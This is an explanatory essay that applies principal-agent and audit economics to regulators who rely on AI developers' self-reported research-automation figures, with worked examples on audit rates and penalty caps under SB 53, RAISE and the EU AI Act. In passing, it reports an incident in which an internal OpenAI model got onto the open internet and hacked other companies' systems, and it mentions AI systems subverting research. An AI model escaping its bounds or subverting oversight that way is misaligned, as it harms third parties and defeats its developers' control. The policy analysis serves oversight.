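# Principal-agent models of regulators who rely on AI developers' self-reported risk indicators

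## What AI developers report about research automation, and why regulators cannot see it directly

Principal-agent theory is the branch of economics that studies dealings in which one party, the principal, sets the terms and the other, the agent, knows more. An insurer is the principal of the drivers it covers, and a tax office is the principal of the people who file returns. The insurer would like to charge reckless drivers more, and the tax office would like to tax higher incomes more heavily, but both have to rely at least partly on what the agents tell them.

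Governments now have this principal-agent relationship with AI developers, particularly over how much AI systems are speeding up the work of building further AI systems. A developer can check its own computing logs, payroll and code, but a regulator mostly can't. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) explains why this gap is hard to close from outside. Companies use the relevant systems internally first, so a great deal of automation could happen before anyone else noticed. The paper has 22 authors, some of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

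Regulators care about this because rules take time to write. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants the US government to set safety standards for AI developers and revise them on a fixed cycle. ARI's blueprint for federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026), responds to the worry that automated research could advance AI capabilities beyond what the standards cover before the next revision. If the government knew that research was running at twice its old speed, it could shorten the cycle.

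### What there is to measure

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines AI research automation as the use of AI to carry out parts of the research pipeline: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. This ranges from a researcher asking a chatbot for hypotheses to a team of AI systems doing everything. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, instead counts any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI research. A reporting rule based on CSET's definition would therefore not cover AI that carries out research tasks without speeding up progress.

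This section distinguishes AI research automation from the acceleration factor. AI research automation is the extent to which AI systems do a developer's research. The acceleration factor is how many times faster that research runs than it would without AI help. An indicator is any figure a developer reports as a sign of either.

The March paper by Chan and colleagues proposes more than a dozen indicators. Some measure what AI systems could do, such as tests on research tasks and randomised trials that compare people with AI. Others measure what happens in practice, including how researchers spend their time, how much faster staff believe they work with AI, and how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions. A third group covers signs of automation in a company's accounts, including the number of researchers, the division of computing power between uses, and the share of research spending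 that goes to capital rather than people. No indicator tracks automation perfectly, so Chan and colleagues want them read together.

Some of these are much easier for an outsider to check than others. Computing logs and payrolls exist whether or not a regulator asks for them. A staff survey about productivity records opinions, and the firm can choose how to word the questions. The paper suggests starting confidential reporting to governments with four indicators: AI use in high-stakes decisions, incidents of AI systems subverting the research process, the division of computing power, and the capital share. None of the four is an acceleration factor. The paper also raises the possibility that governments would receive only industry-wide aggregates. That would weaken each firm's motive to report a flattering number, but a government couldn't use an aggregate to impose a duty on one firm.

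In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an R&D Automation Index in a post titled *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August. Chan and colleagues summarise leading a piece of work as completing it autonomously with only high-level human supervision. They give the starting point as 1% in March, while Anthropic gives it as under 1% in February. Anthropic designed the scale, acknowledges that its own models did the rating, and decided to publish the result. The figure may well be accurate, but outsiders cannot verify it independently.

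The 26% figure also can't be converted directly into a research speedup. If 26% of the work, measured by the time it used to take, now took no time, and the rest were still done step by step at its old pace, research would run 1/(1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast. The true factor could be a good deal higher, because Claude presumably also helps people with much of the other 74%. It could also be lower if people spend the saved time checking Claude's work, or if they have to wait for computing power either way.

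The choice of indicator matters just as much. The same company reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026. A firm that may pick its own indicator can truthfully give a government either 80% or 26%. OpenAI and Google have described their AI use in words, saying that staff use it in nearly all technical work (quoted by Chan and colleagues). Nobody could rank the three companies on this evidence.

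Public test scores so far give regulators conflicting evidence about whether AI progress has sped up. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, notes that Anthropic's own benchmarking puts its recent Mythos models on a new and steeper trend of capability growth, whereas independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. Test scores are also a poor guide to the cause of any speedup, because a company's models will improve faster if it buys more chips.

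### What developers have to report now

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. According to Tam's *United States*, a law-firm survey of the new rules, the act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. They must also send the state's emergency office periodic summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires a published framework. Illinois will add annual independent compliance audits from 2028. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, and the July 2025 code of practice explains how they can comply.

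A developer can satisfy all of this without stating how fast its research is going. Chan and colleagues find that existing American and European frameworks either don't adequately cover internal research use or don't specify which indicators a firm should report. IFP reaches a similar view of the two American statutes, SB 53 and RAISE. The frameworks that firms publish under these laws have to cover models in internal use, but neither law requires any disclosure specific to automated research. IFP gives the example of the July incident in which an internal OpenAI model got onto the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems. By IFP's reading, neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident.

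What the public knows about research automation is therefore mostly what companies have chosen to publish.

### The proposals of 2026

The September paper is the most prominent call for change, partly because of who signed it. Chan and colleagues ask policymakers to consider requiring firms to report standardised indicators to governments and third-party auditors. They group the information by how a government would use it. A government would need to know how firms divide research spending among people, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers to judge whether a runaway acceleration is likely at all. It would watch for the start of one by tracking the fraction of research contributions that AI systems produce and how fast algorithmic efficiency improves. Other reports would cover how people oversee the internal systems and what has gone wrong with those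 systems.

ARI's August blueprint proposes a more detailed scheme, modeled on the reports that listed American companies file with the securities regulator. It would apply to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each would file a confidential report every quarter, plus an extra one within four business days of discovering a material change in research automation. The filings would rest on measures that an examiner can audit, such as the share of computing power used for autonomous work, and on the rate at which people review AI output. The developer's own estimates would only supplement these measures. By that standard, an acceleration factor is a supplement, because it compares the research that happened with the research that would have happened without AI, and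 no log records the latter.

In October, ARI followed with a framework that would make firms disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

IFP wants much of the same information but asks companies to publish it voluntarily, and explicitly recommends against a legal mandate. Its list includes trends in research staff and AI usage, the scale of the tasks that firms delegate to AI, how often people step in, and the gap between a company's internal and public models. It would keep legal mandates for risk management, incident reports, whistleblower protection and the documents that describe how a model should behave. With voluntary publication, the regulator would still depend on the figures that firms choose to release.

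The bills before Congress address research automation only indirectly. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July. According to IFP, it would have developers send the Department of Commerce periodic confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, comes closer to the subject by requiring a report when an internal model has shown, unprompted, that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research. That report would cover what the model can do, and the developer would still judge whether the model had shown this capability.

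Anthropic has been circulating its own draft AI law since mid-October. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that the company's spokesperson listed duties to test the most powerful models, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain strong security. None of the listed duties was to report a figure for research automation. Exame's *Proposta da Anthropic para regular IA vira alvo de críticas* (2026) describes a power in the draft to block models by court order, which extends to automated research that worsens dangers such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. A government would need to know about such research before it could go to court.

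None of these proposals had become law by the end of November 2026. Democrats won both chambers of Congress that month. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) expect a good deal of oversight of AI companies to follow, but they find it unclear what form any legislation will take.

### Why a firm would rather report a low figure

If a mandate passes, the regulator is the principal and the developer is the agent. The regulator wants to learn the developer's true acceleration factor. Economists call this private information the agent's type.

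A type is hidden information, meaning something the agent knows and the principal doesn't. Economists distinguish this from hidden action, where the agent does something the principal can't see, such as skimping on the review of AI-written code. A principal worried about hidden action tries to reward careful conduct, while one worried about hidden information tries to reward candour. Real developers raise both problems, because management's decisions about staff and computing power helped to produce the acceleration factor. But the factor is already fixed by the time the report is due, so the developer can then decide only what to report.

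Reporting a high number can bring a developer further obligations, even though ARI's blueprint sensibly promises that no developer would face a penalty for a truthful disclosure alone. Under the blueprint, a filing can lead to a special examination, findings can tighten the firm's reporting duties, and a developer that crosses a threshold in its own safety framework has to carry out the response it committed to. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments also consider limits on how far capabilities may increase within a given period. These are all triggered obligations, which apply only if the indicator is high enough. Meeting them takes money and time while rivals keep working, and a developer can avoid them by reporting a lower figure. Investors may create the opposite incentive, since a company that is raising money has reason to present its research as fast and heavily automated.

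Reporting a figure that differs from the firm's own best estimate is shading. A rule is incentive-compatible if no type of firm gains by shading. Write C(r, t) for the expected cost to a firm of type t when it reports r, counting everything that the rule attaches to the report. The rule is incentive-compatible when

C(t, t) ≤ C(r, t) for every type t and every possible report r.

Under this condition, the firm does at least as well by reporting the truth as by lying, whatever the truth is. It does not depend on whether the people who run the firm are honest.

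Regulators could try to extract the truth in many ways, such as asking for ranges, demanding ten separate metrics, or offering a choice of supervision packages and seeing which one the firm picks. The revelation principle, which Allan Gibbard, Roger Myerson and other theorists worked out in the 1970s, reduces the number of schemes they need to consider. For any scheme in which each type of firm responds in whatever way suits it best, there is a simpler one that asks the firm for its type, treats each type exactly as the original scheme did, and makes truth the best answer.

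An example shows how the proof works. Suppose that under some complicated scheme, a firm with a true factor of 2.5 does best by reporting 1.8, and the regulator, anticipating this, requires stronger security from any firm that reports 1.8. The regulator could instead ask for the true figure and promise to treat a report of 2.5 just as it used to treat a report of 1.8. The firm would then have no reason to lie, because any lie would get it treatment that it could have had under the old scheme but chose not to take.

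So to find out what a regulator can achieve, it is enough to compare rules under which a firm does at least as well by reporting truthfully as by lying. The revelation principle doesn't guarantee that such a rule will be cheap or that it will get the regulator everything it wants. It also assumes that the regulator can commit in advance to how it will use the firm's report. If a firm expects the regulator to break that commitment after a report of 2.5, the firm will not be indifferent between reporting 2.5 and 1.8.

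### The standard example

One invented developer will serve for all the calculations from here on. Its numbers are made up, and chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

The developer's acceleration factor, measured against the same research without AI help, is either low (1.3) or high (2.5). The developer knows which it is, but the regulator knows only that the probability is 70% for low and 30% for high. Only a report of "high" triggers an obligation, which costs the developer D = $400 million and might represent tighter security or a delayed release. The regulator can audit a report for $10 million. If it discovers that a "low" report was false, the developer must meet the obligation and also pay a penalty of F = $1,600 million.

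| True factor | Report | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | "low" | nothing |
| 1.3 | "high" | $400 million |
| 2.5 | "high" | $400 million |
| 2.5 | "low", and the regulator never finds out | nothing |
| 2.5 | "low", and the regulator finds out | $2,000 million |

A developer at 1.3 has no reason to claim 2.5, because doing so would cost it $400 million. Only the developer at 2.5 has an incentive to misreport, since it could avoid that cost by claiming 1.3.

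If the regulator never audits, telling the truth costs that developer $400 million and lying costs it nothing. The rule is therefore not incentive compatible, and both types report "low". The regulator learns nothing from the filing, so it still believes there is a 30% chance of a high factor. Its best estimate of the factor is still the average, 0.7 × 1.3 + 0.3 × 2.5 = 1.66.

Even if half of the developers at 2.5 reported truthfully out of principle, a "low" report would still come from a developer at 2.5 with probability 0.15/(0.15 + 0.70), or about 18%. This also hurts a developer at 1.3, which cannot show that its own report is true. An audit costing $10 million would determine whether a report is true.

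## How many audits make truthful reporting the firm's best choice

A regulator can keep developers honest without auditing every report. In the standard example, no developer gains by falsely reporting "high", so the regulator can accept those reports unchecked and audit only "low" ones.

Economists call this costly state verification. The principal can learn the truth behind a report only by paying for an audit. Townsend (1979) introduced the idea in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* to explain why loans are so simple. A firm that borrows for a risky project usually owes a fixed sum, even though a repayment that varied with the project's returns would share the risk better. In Townsend's model, the firm sees the returns but anyone else has to pay to verify them, so the two sides agree beforehand which reports will lead to verification.

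The agreement must meet two conditions to leave the firm no motive to break it. First, the firm must owe the same amount after every unverified report, since otherwise it would always choose the one with the lowest payment. Second, when the firm asks for verification, it must pay less than that fixed amount, even including the cost of verification. The best contract that meets both conditions requires verification only of low returns. This is ordinary debt, in which the firm either pays a fixed sum or declares bankruptcy and submits to an investigation. *Incentive-Compatible Debt Contracts* (Gale and Hellwig, 1985) derives the same contract in a model of borrowing and lending.

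Some commercial contracts also rely on reports that one side can pay to check. In 2017 Cardiva Medical agreed to pay the seller, a medical device developer, 5% of Cardiva's net sales of certain products, up to a cap of $7.5 million. Cardiva reports its sales every quarter, and the seller may send in an independent accountant. Ball and Pekkarinen (2024), in *Optimal Auction Design with Contingent Payments and Costly Verification*, work out the best rule for such deals. Under this rule, the seller audits only when the buyer claims to owe less than the cap, because a buyer already paying the maximum can't owe more.

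### The truth-telling condition

Let p be the probability that the regulator audits a "low" report. Let d be the detection rate, meaning the probability that an audit of a false report discovers that it is false. As before, D is the cost of the obligation and F is the penalty. A developer at 2.5 that tells the truth pays D. If it lies, it pays D + F with probability p·d and otherwise pays nothing. Lying therefore costs it p·d·(D + F) on average, and it does at least as well by telling the truth when

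p·d·(D + F) ≥ D.

If audits are perfect (d = 1), the regulator needs to audit at least one in five "low" reports (p ≥ 400/2,000 = 0.2). Only developers at 1.3 will then report "low". They make up 70% of developers, so the expected audit cost is 0.7 × 0.2 × $10 million = $1.4 million per filing, far less than a $400 million obligation.

Worse audits have to be more frequent:

| Detection rate | Audit probability needed | Expected cost of audits per filing |
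|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | $1.4 million |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | $2.8 million |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | $5.6 million |
| below 0.2 | no probability is enough | – |

The last row matters most for AI developers. If audits catch only 15% of false reports, lying costs an expected 0.15 × $2,000 million = $300 million even when the regulator audits every firm, while telling the truth costs $400 million. Instead of more audits, the regulator would need better audits, a cheaper obligation or a larger penalty, though a statute or the firm's own assets may cap the penalty.

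The condition does not depend on the share of fast developers, so the regulator can be quite wrong about the 30% and still choose the right audit probability, although it will misjudge its budget. The condition assumes that managers care only about the expected cost in dollars. Managers who also fear a scandal would report truthfully with fewer audits, while those who expect to leave before the auditors arrive would need more.

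### Why random audits beat certain ones

Under Townsend's basic contract, a given report is either always verified or never verified. A regulator that followed this pattern would audit every "low" report, at an expected cost of 0.7 × $10 million = $7 million, five times what it needs to spend. If an audit is guaranteed, a lie costs the firm $2,000 million, but anything above $400 million would deter it.

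Townsend starts from the best non-random contract and observes that a firm with high returns strictly prefers to report honestly under it. The principal can therefore save money by auditing low reports slightly less often, without making any lie attractive. Townsend calls this a major criticism of his own non-random scheme, and notes that bank examiners and tax authorities already randomise to some extent.

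*Samurai Accountant* (Border and Sobel, 1987) extended the analysis to any number of types. For each level of wealth the agent might report, the principal sets a payment, an audit probability, and a payment that replaces the first one if an audit takes place. The agent can never owe more than he has. Under every efficient scheme, the audit probability falls as reported wealth rises, and the principal never audits the highest report. In an example with three levels of wealth, the scheme that raises the most money audits the lowest report with probability 3/5 and the middle one with probability 1/5.

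For acceleration factors, this means that a regulator with several reporting bands should audit the lowest band most often. Most audits will then go to the developers that the regulator expects to be slow and harmless, which looks odd. Border and Sobel acknowledge the same oddity in taxation, but reply that the tax office audits people because they report low wealth, whatever their real wealth, and that it can take account of visible traits such as occupation. Similarly, a regulator should be more suspicious of a reported factor of 1.3 if the company has doubled its computing power and stopped hiring researchers.

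### Rewards for audited honesty

Border and Sobel also find that an audit should never leave an honest agent worse off. In general the principal should give him a rebate after an audit, so honest agents hope to be audited.

In the standard example, a rebate lets the regulator audit less often. Suppose the regulator charges every developer that reports "low" a fee of $80 million and audits one "low" report in six. If an audit confirms the report, the regulator cancels the fee and pays the developer $400 million. A developer at 1.3 then pays $80 million five times out of six and receives $400 million the sixth time, so it breaks even on average. A developer at 2.5 that lies pays $80 million with probability 5/6 and $2,000 million with probability 1/6. Its expected payment is $400 million, exactly what it would pay if it told the truth. Because a liar now pays the fee even when it isn't audited,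 the regulator can deter lying by auditing one "low" report in six instead of one in five.

The regulator's expected spending on audits falls from $1.4 million to about $1.17 million per filing, but to save that $230,000 it would have to pay $400 million to one slow developer in six. No legislature would vote for this, and it is hard to argue that one should. Border and Sobel rule out net payments to the agent for a related reason. Without a limit on rewards, the principal could keep saving on audits by offering larger rewards less often, and eventually nobody would believe the offer.

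Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png proposed rewards of this kind in 1989 for agents who dislike risk. Roger (2012), in *Optimal contract under moral hazard with soft information*, objects that nobody uses them. He points out that executives' contracts contain many kinds of conditional payments but usually no bonus for not misleading shareholders.

I think the objection is much weaker when the reward isn't money.

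*Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026) studies a regulator that sets pollution limits and can neither pay firms nor fine them. Each firm privately knows the strictest limit under which it would still operate, and an inspection reveals that limit perfectly. Under the best scheme, the regulator randomly inspects firms in the middle of the range and gives those that reported honestly a looser limit than they would have had without an inspection. An AI regulator could similarly let a developer that passes an audit wait longer before its next filing.

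Developers could also supply some of the proof. *The Division of Surplus and the Burden of Proof* (Kattwinkel and Preusser, 2025) models an agent and a principal who can each pay for conclusive evidence, as when a taxpayer commissions certified accounts. An agent who is hiding something never pays for evidence that would expose him. The principal therefore offers a refund for proof of honesty, which saves it some audits and makes honesty more attractive. In this model, it is never optimal to audit any report with certainty. A developer at 1.3 would welcome the refund option, since its report otherwise looks the same as a liar's, but the option works only if conclusive evidence exists.

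### A regulator that expects honesty has no reason to audit

If the regulator audits one "low" report in five, no developer lies, so the regulator knows in advance that every audit will confirm a truthful report. Once the reports are in, an audit can no longer change what developers reported, and the regulator would spend $10 million on it and learn nothing. A regulator that is short of money will want to skip the audits, and developers that expect this will start to lie.

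Border and Sobel avoid this problem by assuming that the principal can commit to its audit policy. Reinganum and Wilde (1986) dropped that assumption in a model of tax compliance, and Khalil (1997) studied costly auditing without commitment.

Suppose that audits are perfect and that correcting a false report is worth $100 million to the regulator. After a "low" report, it will spend $10 million on an audit only if the report has at least a 10% chance of being false. If no developer lied, the regulator would never audit, and then lying would pay. If every developer at 2.5 lied, 30% of "low" reports would be false, the regulator would audit all of them, and then lying would be ruinous. The only equilibrium lies in between, where exactly 10% of "low" reports are false and the regulator doesn't mind whether it audits or not. If x is the share of developers at 2.5 that lie, then

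0.3x / (0.3x + 0.7) = 0.1, which gives x ≈ 0.26.

About 26% of fast developers lie. Some will lie while others tell the truth only if both choices cost them the same, so the regulator still audits one "low" report in five. It spends slightly more on audits than before and misses four out of five false reports. If each missed report counts as a $100 million loss, the regulator's expected loss is about $7.8 million per filing, compared with $1.4 million if it could commit to an audit rate in advance.

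A larger penalty doesn't reduce lying, because x depends only on the cost of an audit and the value of a correction. If F doubles to $3,200 million, the regulator needs to audit only 11% of "low" reports to keep developers indifferent, but x stays at 26%. Cutting the cost of an audit to $5 million lowers x to about 12%. A regulator that kept the fines would also have a much stronger motive to audit, but it would have a motive to find fault with honest firms too.

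A legislature can solve part of the problem by making audits compulsory, as Illinois has done with annual compliance audits beginning in 2028. Another solution is to give the decision about audits to someone with different incentives. Melumad and Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, show that a government can do as well as it would with full commitment by handing audit policy to a manager whose pay depends on publicly observable totals. The government couldn't achieve this by committing itself directly to the same totals.

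Ahmadzadeh considers a regulator that can commit to its standards but not to its inspections. The regulator can bind itself to impose an impossibly strict limit on any firm it was supposed to inspect but didn't. The firm would then refuse to operate and the regulator would gain nothing, so the regulator inspects. The drawback is that inspections in the best scheme of this kind are certain rather than random.

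An AI law could copy this by barring a developer that reports "low" from releasing a model until the regulator has audited the report. A regulator that wanted the model released would then do the audit. In the standard example, this means auditing every "low" report, at an expected cost of $7 million. That is only slightly better than the $7.8 million loss without commitment, so most of the benefit of commitment comes from being able to commit to random audits.

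### A few developers and fewer auditors

So far we have assumed that the regulator can buy as many audits as it wants. A real regulator would have a fixed team, and only a handful of people may know how to audit an AI research programme.

Suppose a regulator oversees seven developers like the one in the standard example, with independent acceleration factors, but can audit only one per round, chosen at random from those that report "low". If the other six are truthful, some of them will probably report "high" and drop out of the draw, so a developer that lies has about a 20.4% chance of being audited, which is just enough to deter it. But if it expects the other six to report "low" whatever their true factors, its chance of an audit is only 1/7, or about 14%. Lying then costs an expected $286 million, which is too little to deter it, so it will lie too. Honesty and lying are therefore both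 self-fulfilling, since each developer does what it expects the others to do. With five developers, the chance of an audit can't fall below 20%, and the problem disappears.

*Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) solves a general problem of this type. A principal divides something desirable, such as carbon permits, among several agents who all want more of it. The principal can commit to a rule and can verify a fixed number of agents perfectly and for free. Under the best rule, it never audits modest requests, and it puts larger ones in a random pool where the chance of an audit grows with the size of the request. An agent caught lying gets nothing. An honest agent gets its full request if audited and less if not, so here too honest agents benefit from being audited. As the number of agents grows, the solution approaches the one for costly state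 verification. With only a handful of frontier developers, the fixed-capacity version seems to fit better.

Brzustowski and Erlanson look for a rule under which honesty is an equilibrium. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) instead assume that agents will settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the principal. They also assume that audits are perfect, that the principal can commit, and that the penalty for a false claim is at least as large as the payment it would bring. They prove that the agents on one side of a threshold, those who would gain most from lying, all make whichever false claim pays best, while the rest tell the truth. If that carries over to AI developers, a regulator should be suspicious when many of them report the same convenient figure.

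Das and colleagues give a fast method for finding an audit rule that is as close to the best as the principal likes, and prove that an exactly best rule may not exist. In the standard example, a developer at 2.5 is indifferent between truth and lying when the audit probability is exactly 0.2, and a pessimistic regulator must assume it lies. Any probability above 0.2 makes the developer prefer truth, but a slightly lower one, still above 0.2, would also work and cost less. In practice, the regulator could choose 0.21 and pay $70,000 more per filing than at 0.2.

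They also find that, under certain conditions, the principal gains nothing by waiting to see all the reports before setting its audit probabilities. But their proof relies on a population so large that no single report affects the overall pattern. With seven developers, one report can change it a great deal.

### What Danish taxpayers did

The best evidence on how people respond to audits comes from taxes. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment run with the Danish tax authority on more than 40,000 income tax filers. The authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The following year it sent letters to randomly chosen people in both groups, telling some that they would certainly be audited and others that they had a 50% chance of being audited.

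Danish employers and banks report most income directly to the tax authority. The auditors found that people had failed to declare well under 1% of this income, compared with roughly 40% of the income that no third party reported. The earlier audits and the warning letters both led people to declare more self-reported income, but neither changed how much they declared of the income that a third party had already reported.

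The truth-telling condition explains this pattern fairly well. When an employer has already filed the figure, the tax office can compare the two numbers for almost nothing, so p·d is close to 1 and a lie is almost certain to be caught. When nobody else has filed a figure, p·d depends on a rare and expensive audit. The same people were honest about their wages and dishonest about their side income, which suggests that their honesty depended mainly on the chance of being caught.

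An acceleration factor is self-reported in this sense because no employer or bank holds a separate record of it, but other parties do have records of some of its inputs. Cloud providers and chip suppliers know roughly how much computing power a developer buys, and payroll records show how many researchers it employs. The Danish results suggest that regulators can expect fairly honest figures for these inputs. It would be a mistake to apply the 40% figure to AI developers, though, because a large company has more lawyers than an individual taxpayer and more people who know the truth.

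### What an audit of an acceleration factor could establish

Townsend, Border and Sobel, and most of their successors assume that an audit reveals the agent's type exactly. A tax auditor can sometimes get close to that, because the income was a definite sum that went somewhere. An acceleration factor depends partly on research that never happened, so no record can establish its value.

An auditor can still confirm that the computing logs and staff numbers behind the report are genuine, and that the developer applied its stated method to them. It can also prove shading without learning the true factor by finding the developer's own best estimate, but only if somebody wrote that estimate down. For example, if the board approved a budget on the assumption that research was running 2.5 times as fast, and the filing gave 1.3, the auditor has found a false report.

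Without such a document, the auditor has to make its own estimate and compare it with the report. Suppose its estimates are normally distributed around the true factor with a standard deviation of 0.5. To avoid punishing honest developers, the regulator sets the threshold at 2.12, which the estimate for an honest developer at 1.3 would exceed only 5% of the time. An audit would then catch a developer at 2.5 about 78% of the time, and the regulator would need to audit 26% of "low" reports. If the standard deviation is 1, the threshold rises to about 2.9, the detection rate drops to 33%, and the regulator has to audit 61% of "low" reports. Above a standard deviation of about 1.5, the detection rate falls below 20%, and even auditing every "low" report would not make truthful reporting the firm's best choice.

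This imprecision also costs honest developers money. With a standard deviation of 1, an honest developer at 1.3 faces an audit with probability 0.61 and is wrongly billed $2,000 million in 5% of audits, so its expected loss is $61 million per filing. It would have a good case for some reward when an audit clears it.

Small lies are even harder to catch. Roger models audits as sampling, as accountants do, so the chance of discovering a lie grows with its size and approaches zero for the smallest lies. In his model, the agent's pay must also depend on the reported result, so that the agent has a reason to work hard. Roger finds that under these conditions, complete truth-telling is never an equilibrium.

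The same thing can happen with acceleration factors. Suppose the obligation rises linearly from zero at a report of 1.3 to $400 million at 2.5. The regulator audits 26% of reports, and its estimates have a standard deviation of 0.5. It punishes a developer only when its estimate exceeds the report by more than a threshold, which is set so that an honest developer would have a 5% chance of being punished. A developer whose true factor is 2.5 saves $33 million on the obligation by reporting 2.4, and adds only about $11 million to its expected penalties. Its best choice is to report a little under 2.0.

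## Penalties that are too small or cannot be collected

A regulator whose audits miss too many false reports could try raising the penalty. Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968) gives the classic argument for doing so. Catching offenders takes police, judges and juries, while a larger fine costs the state almost nothing. If offenders care only about the expected punishment, meaning the probability of conviction times the fine, the state can halve the probability, double the fine and have the same number of offences for less money. It can keep repeating this, so the cheapest policy is a tiny probability of conviction and an enormous fine.

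The truth-telling condition gives the same result. With perfect audits, raising the penalty from $1,600 million to $39,600 million would cut the share of "low" reports that must be audited from one in five to one in a hundred, and the expected audit cost per filing from $1.4 million to $70,000.

Becker himself noted that some offenders like taking risks, and that against them the state does better with a moderate probability of punishment and a moderate penalty. He also noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict if the punishment is very high.

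They would have good reason to refuse if audits make mistakes. Suppose, as before, that an audit catches 78% of lies and wrongly condemns 5% of honest developers. An honest developer at 1.3 then loses about $26 million per filing on average, whichever combination of audits and penalties the regulator picks. Under the larger penalty, the developer faces roughly a 1 in 1,560 chance with each filing of a $40 billion bill, which few companies could survive.

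### When the firm cannot pay

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) studies people who could cause more damage than they can pay for. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because he loses everything either way. An electricity company with assets of $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, since the most it can lose is $100 million. Summers made the same point in 1983, in a simpler model without insurance.

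Write A for the developer's assets, and suppose they at least cover the obligation. If the regulator catches a lie, the developer pays either D + F or A, whichever is smaller. The truth-telling condition becomes

p·d·min(D + F, A) ≥ D.

With perfect audits and assets of $1,000 million, the regulator has to audit 40% of "low" reports, and raising F won't reduce that share. Auditing 1% of them would deter only a developer with at least $40 billion to lose. A developer with less than $400 million couldn't afford the obligation, so telling the truth would certainly bankrupt it, while lying would bankrupt it only if the auditors caught it.

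Economists have often treated uncollectable penalties and undetected offenses as one problem. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan propose separating them in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*. The distinction matters for a regulator because a larger fine can make up for a low detection rate but not for an offender's inability to pay.

Shavell also finds that a shortage of assets does less damage under some legal rules than others. Under strict liability, people pay for every accident they cause, so taking care only makes it less likely that they will have to pay. Under the negligence rule, people who took proper care pay nothing, and this stronger incentive leads some people to take proper care even though their assets are less than the harm they might cause. A penalty for false reports resembles the negligence rule, since a developer can avoid it by telling the truth. A developer with $2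 billion would report honestly if it had a one-in-five chance of being audited, even if the fine were $10 billion, which it could never pay.

### What the law lets a regulator collect

A firm's assets limit the penalty it can pay. The statute may set a lower limit, and courts may refuse to enforce even the amount the statute allows. The effective limit is the lowest of these, which for large AI developers in the United States is clearly the statutory one.

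California's SB 53 lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. According to the act's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this penalty applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. The maximum for one violation is therefore less than 0.2% of that revenue. Smaller frontier developers are also prohibited from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty does not apply to them.

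New York's RAISE Act allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one (New York State Senate, *Section 1427*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) sets the same limits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

Legislators in California and New York had considered larger penalties. SB 53's maximum was cut from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives New York's original limits as $10 million and $30 million. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have limited penalties to 10% of the cost of computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's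 SB 53*.

The EU's AI Act also ties the maximum fine to the firm's turnover. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model for offences that include giving the Commission misleading information in reply to a formal request. The maximum is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure applies only to firms with turnover below €500 million. For a developer with turnover of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million.

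The table shows how many "low" reports a regulator would have to audit to protect the $400 million obligation, assuming it always imposes the maximum penalty and the developer can pay.

| Rule | Maximum fine | Audits needed if d = 1 | Audits needed if d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | 99.8% | no rate is enough |
| RAISE Act and SB 315, later violations | $3 million | 99.3% | no rate is enough |
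| RAISE Act before the amendment, later violations | $30 million | 93% | no rate is enough |
| SB 1047, later violations, computing cost of $1 billion | $300 million | 57% | no rate is enough |
| EU AI Act, turnover of $20 billion | $600 million | 40% | 80% |
| Standard example | $1,600 million | 20% | 40% |

With a $1 million fine, a developer caught lying owes almost nothing beyond the obligation it should have met anyway, so the regulator must catch nearly every lie to deter lying. Even a regulator that audits every "low" report needs F to be at least D(1 − d)/d, which is $400 million if audits catch only half of the lies. The cuts in California and New York make little difference here, because the original fines were also far too small for an obligation of this size.

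The problem is probably worse than the table shows, because the condition assumes that a developer caught misreporting still bears the full cost of the obligation. If the obligation was to delay a release and the model is already on sale, the regulator can no longer impose that delay. If the developer ends up bearing only half the obligation's cost, the fine must be at least $200 million to deter misreporting, even if the regulator audits every report perfectly.

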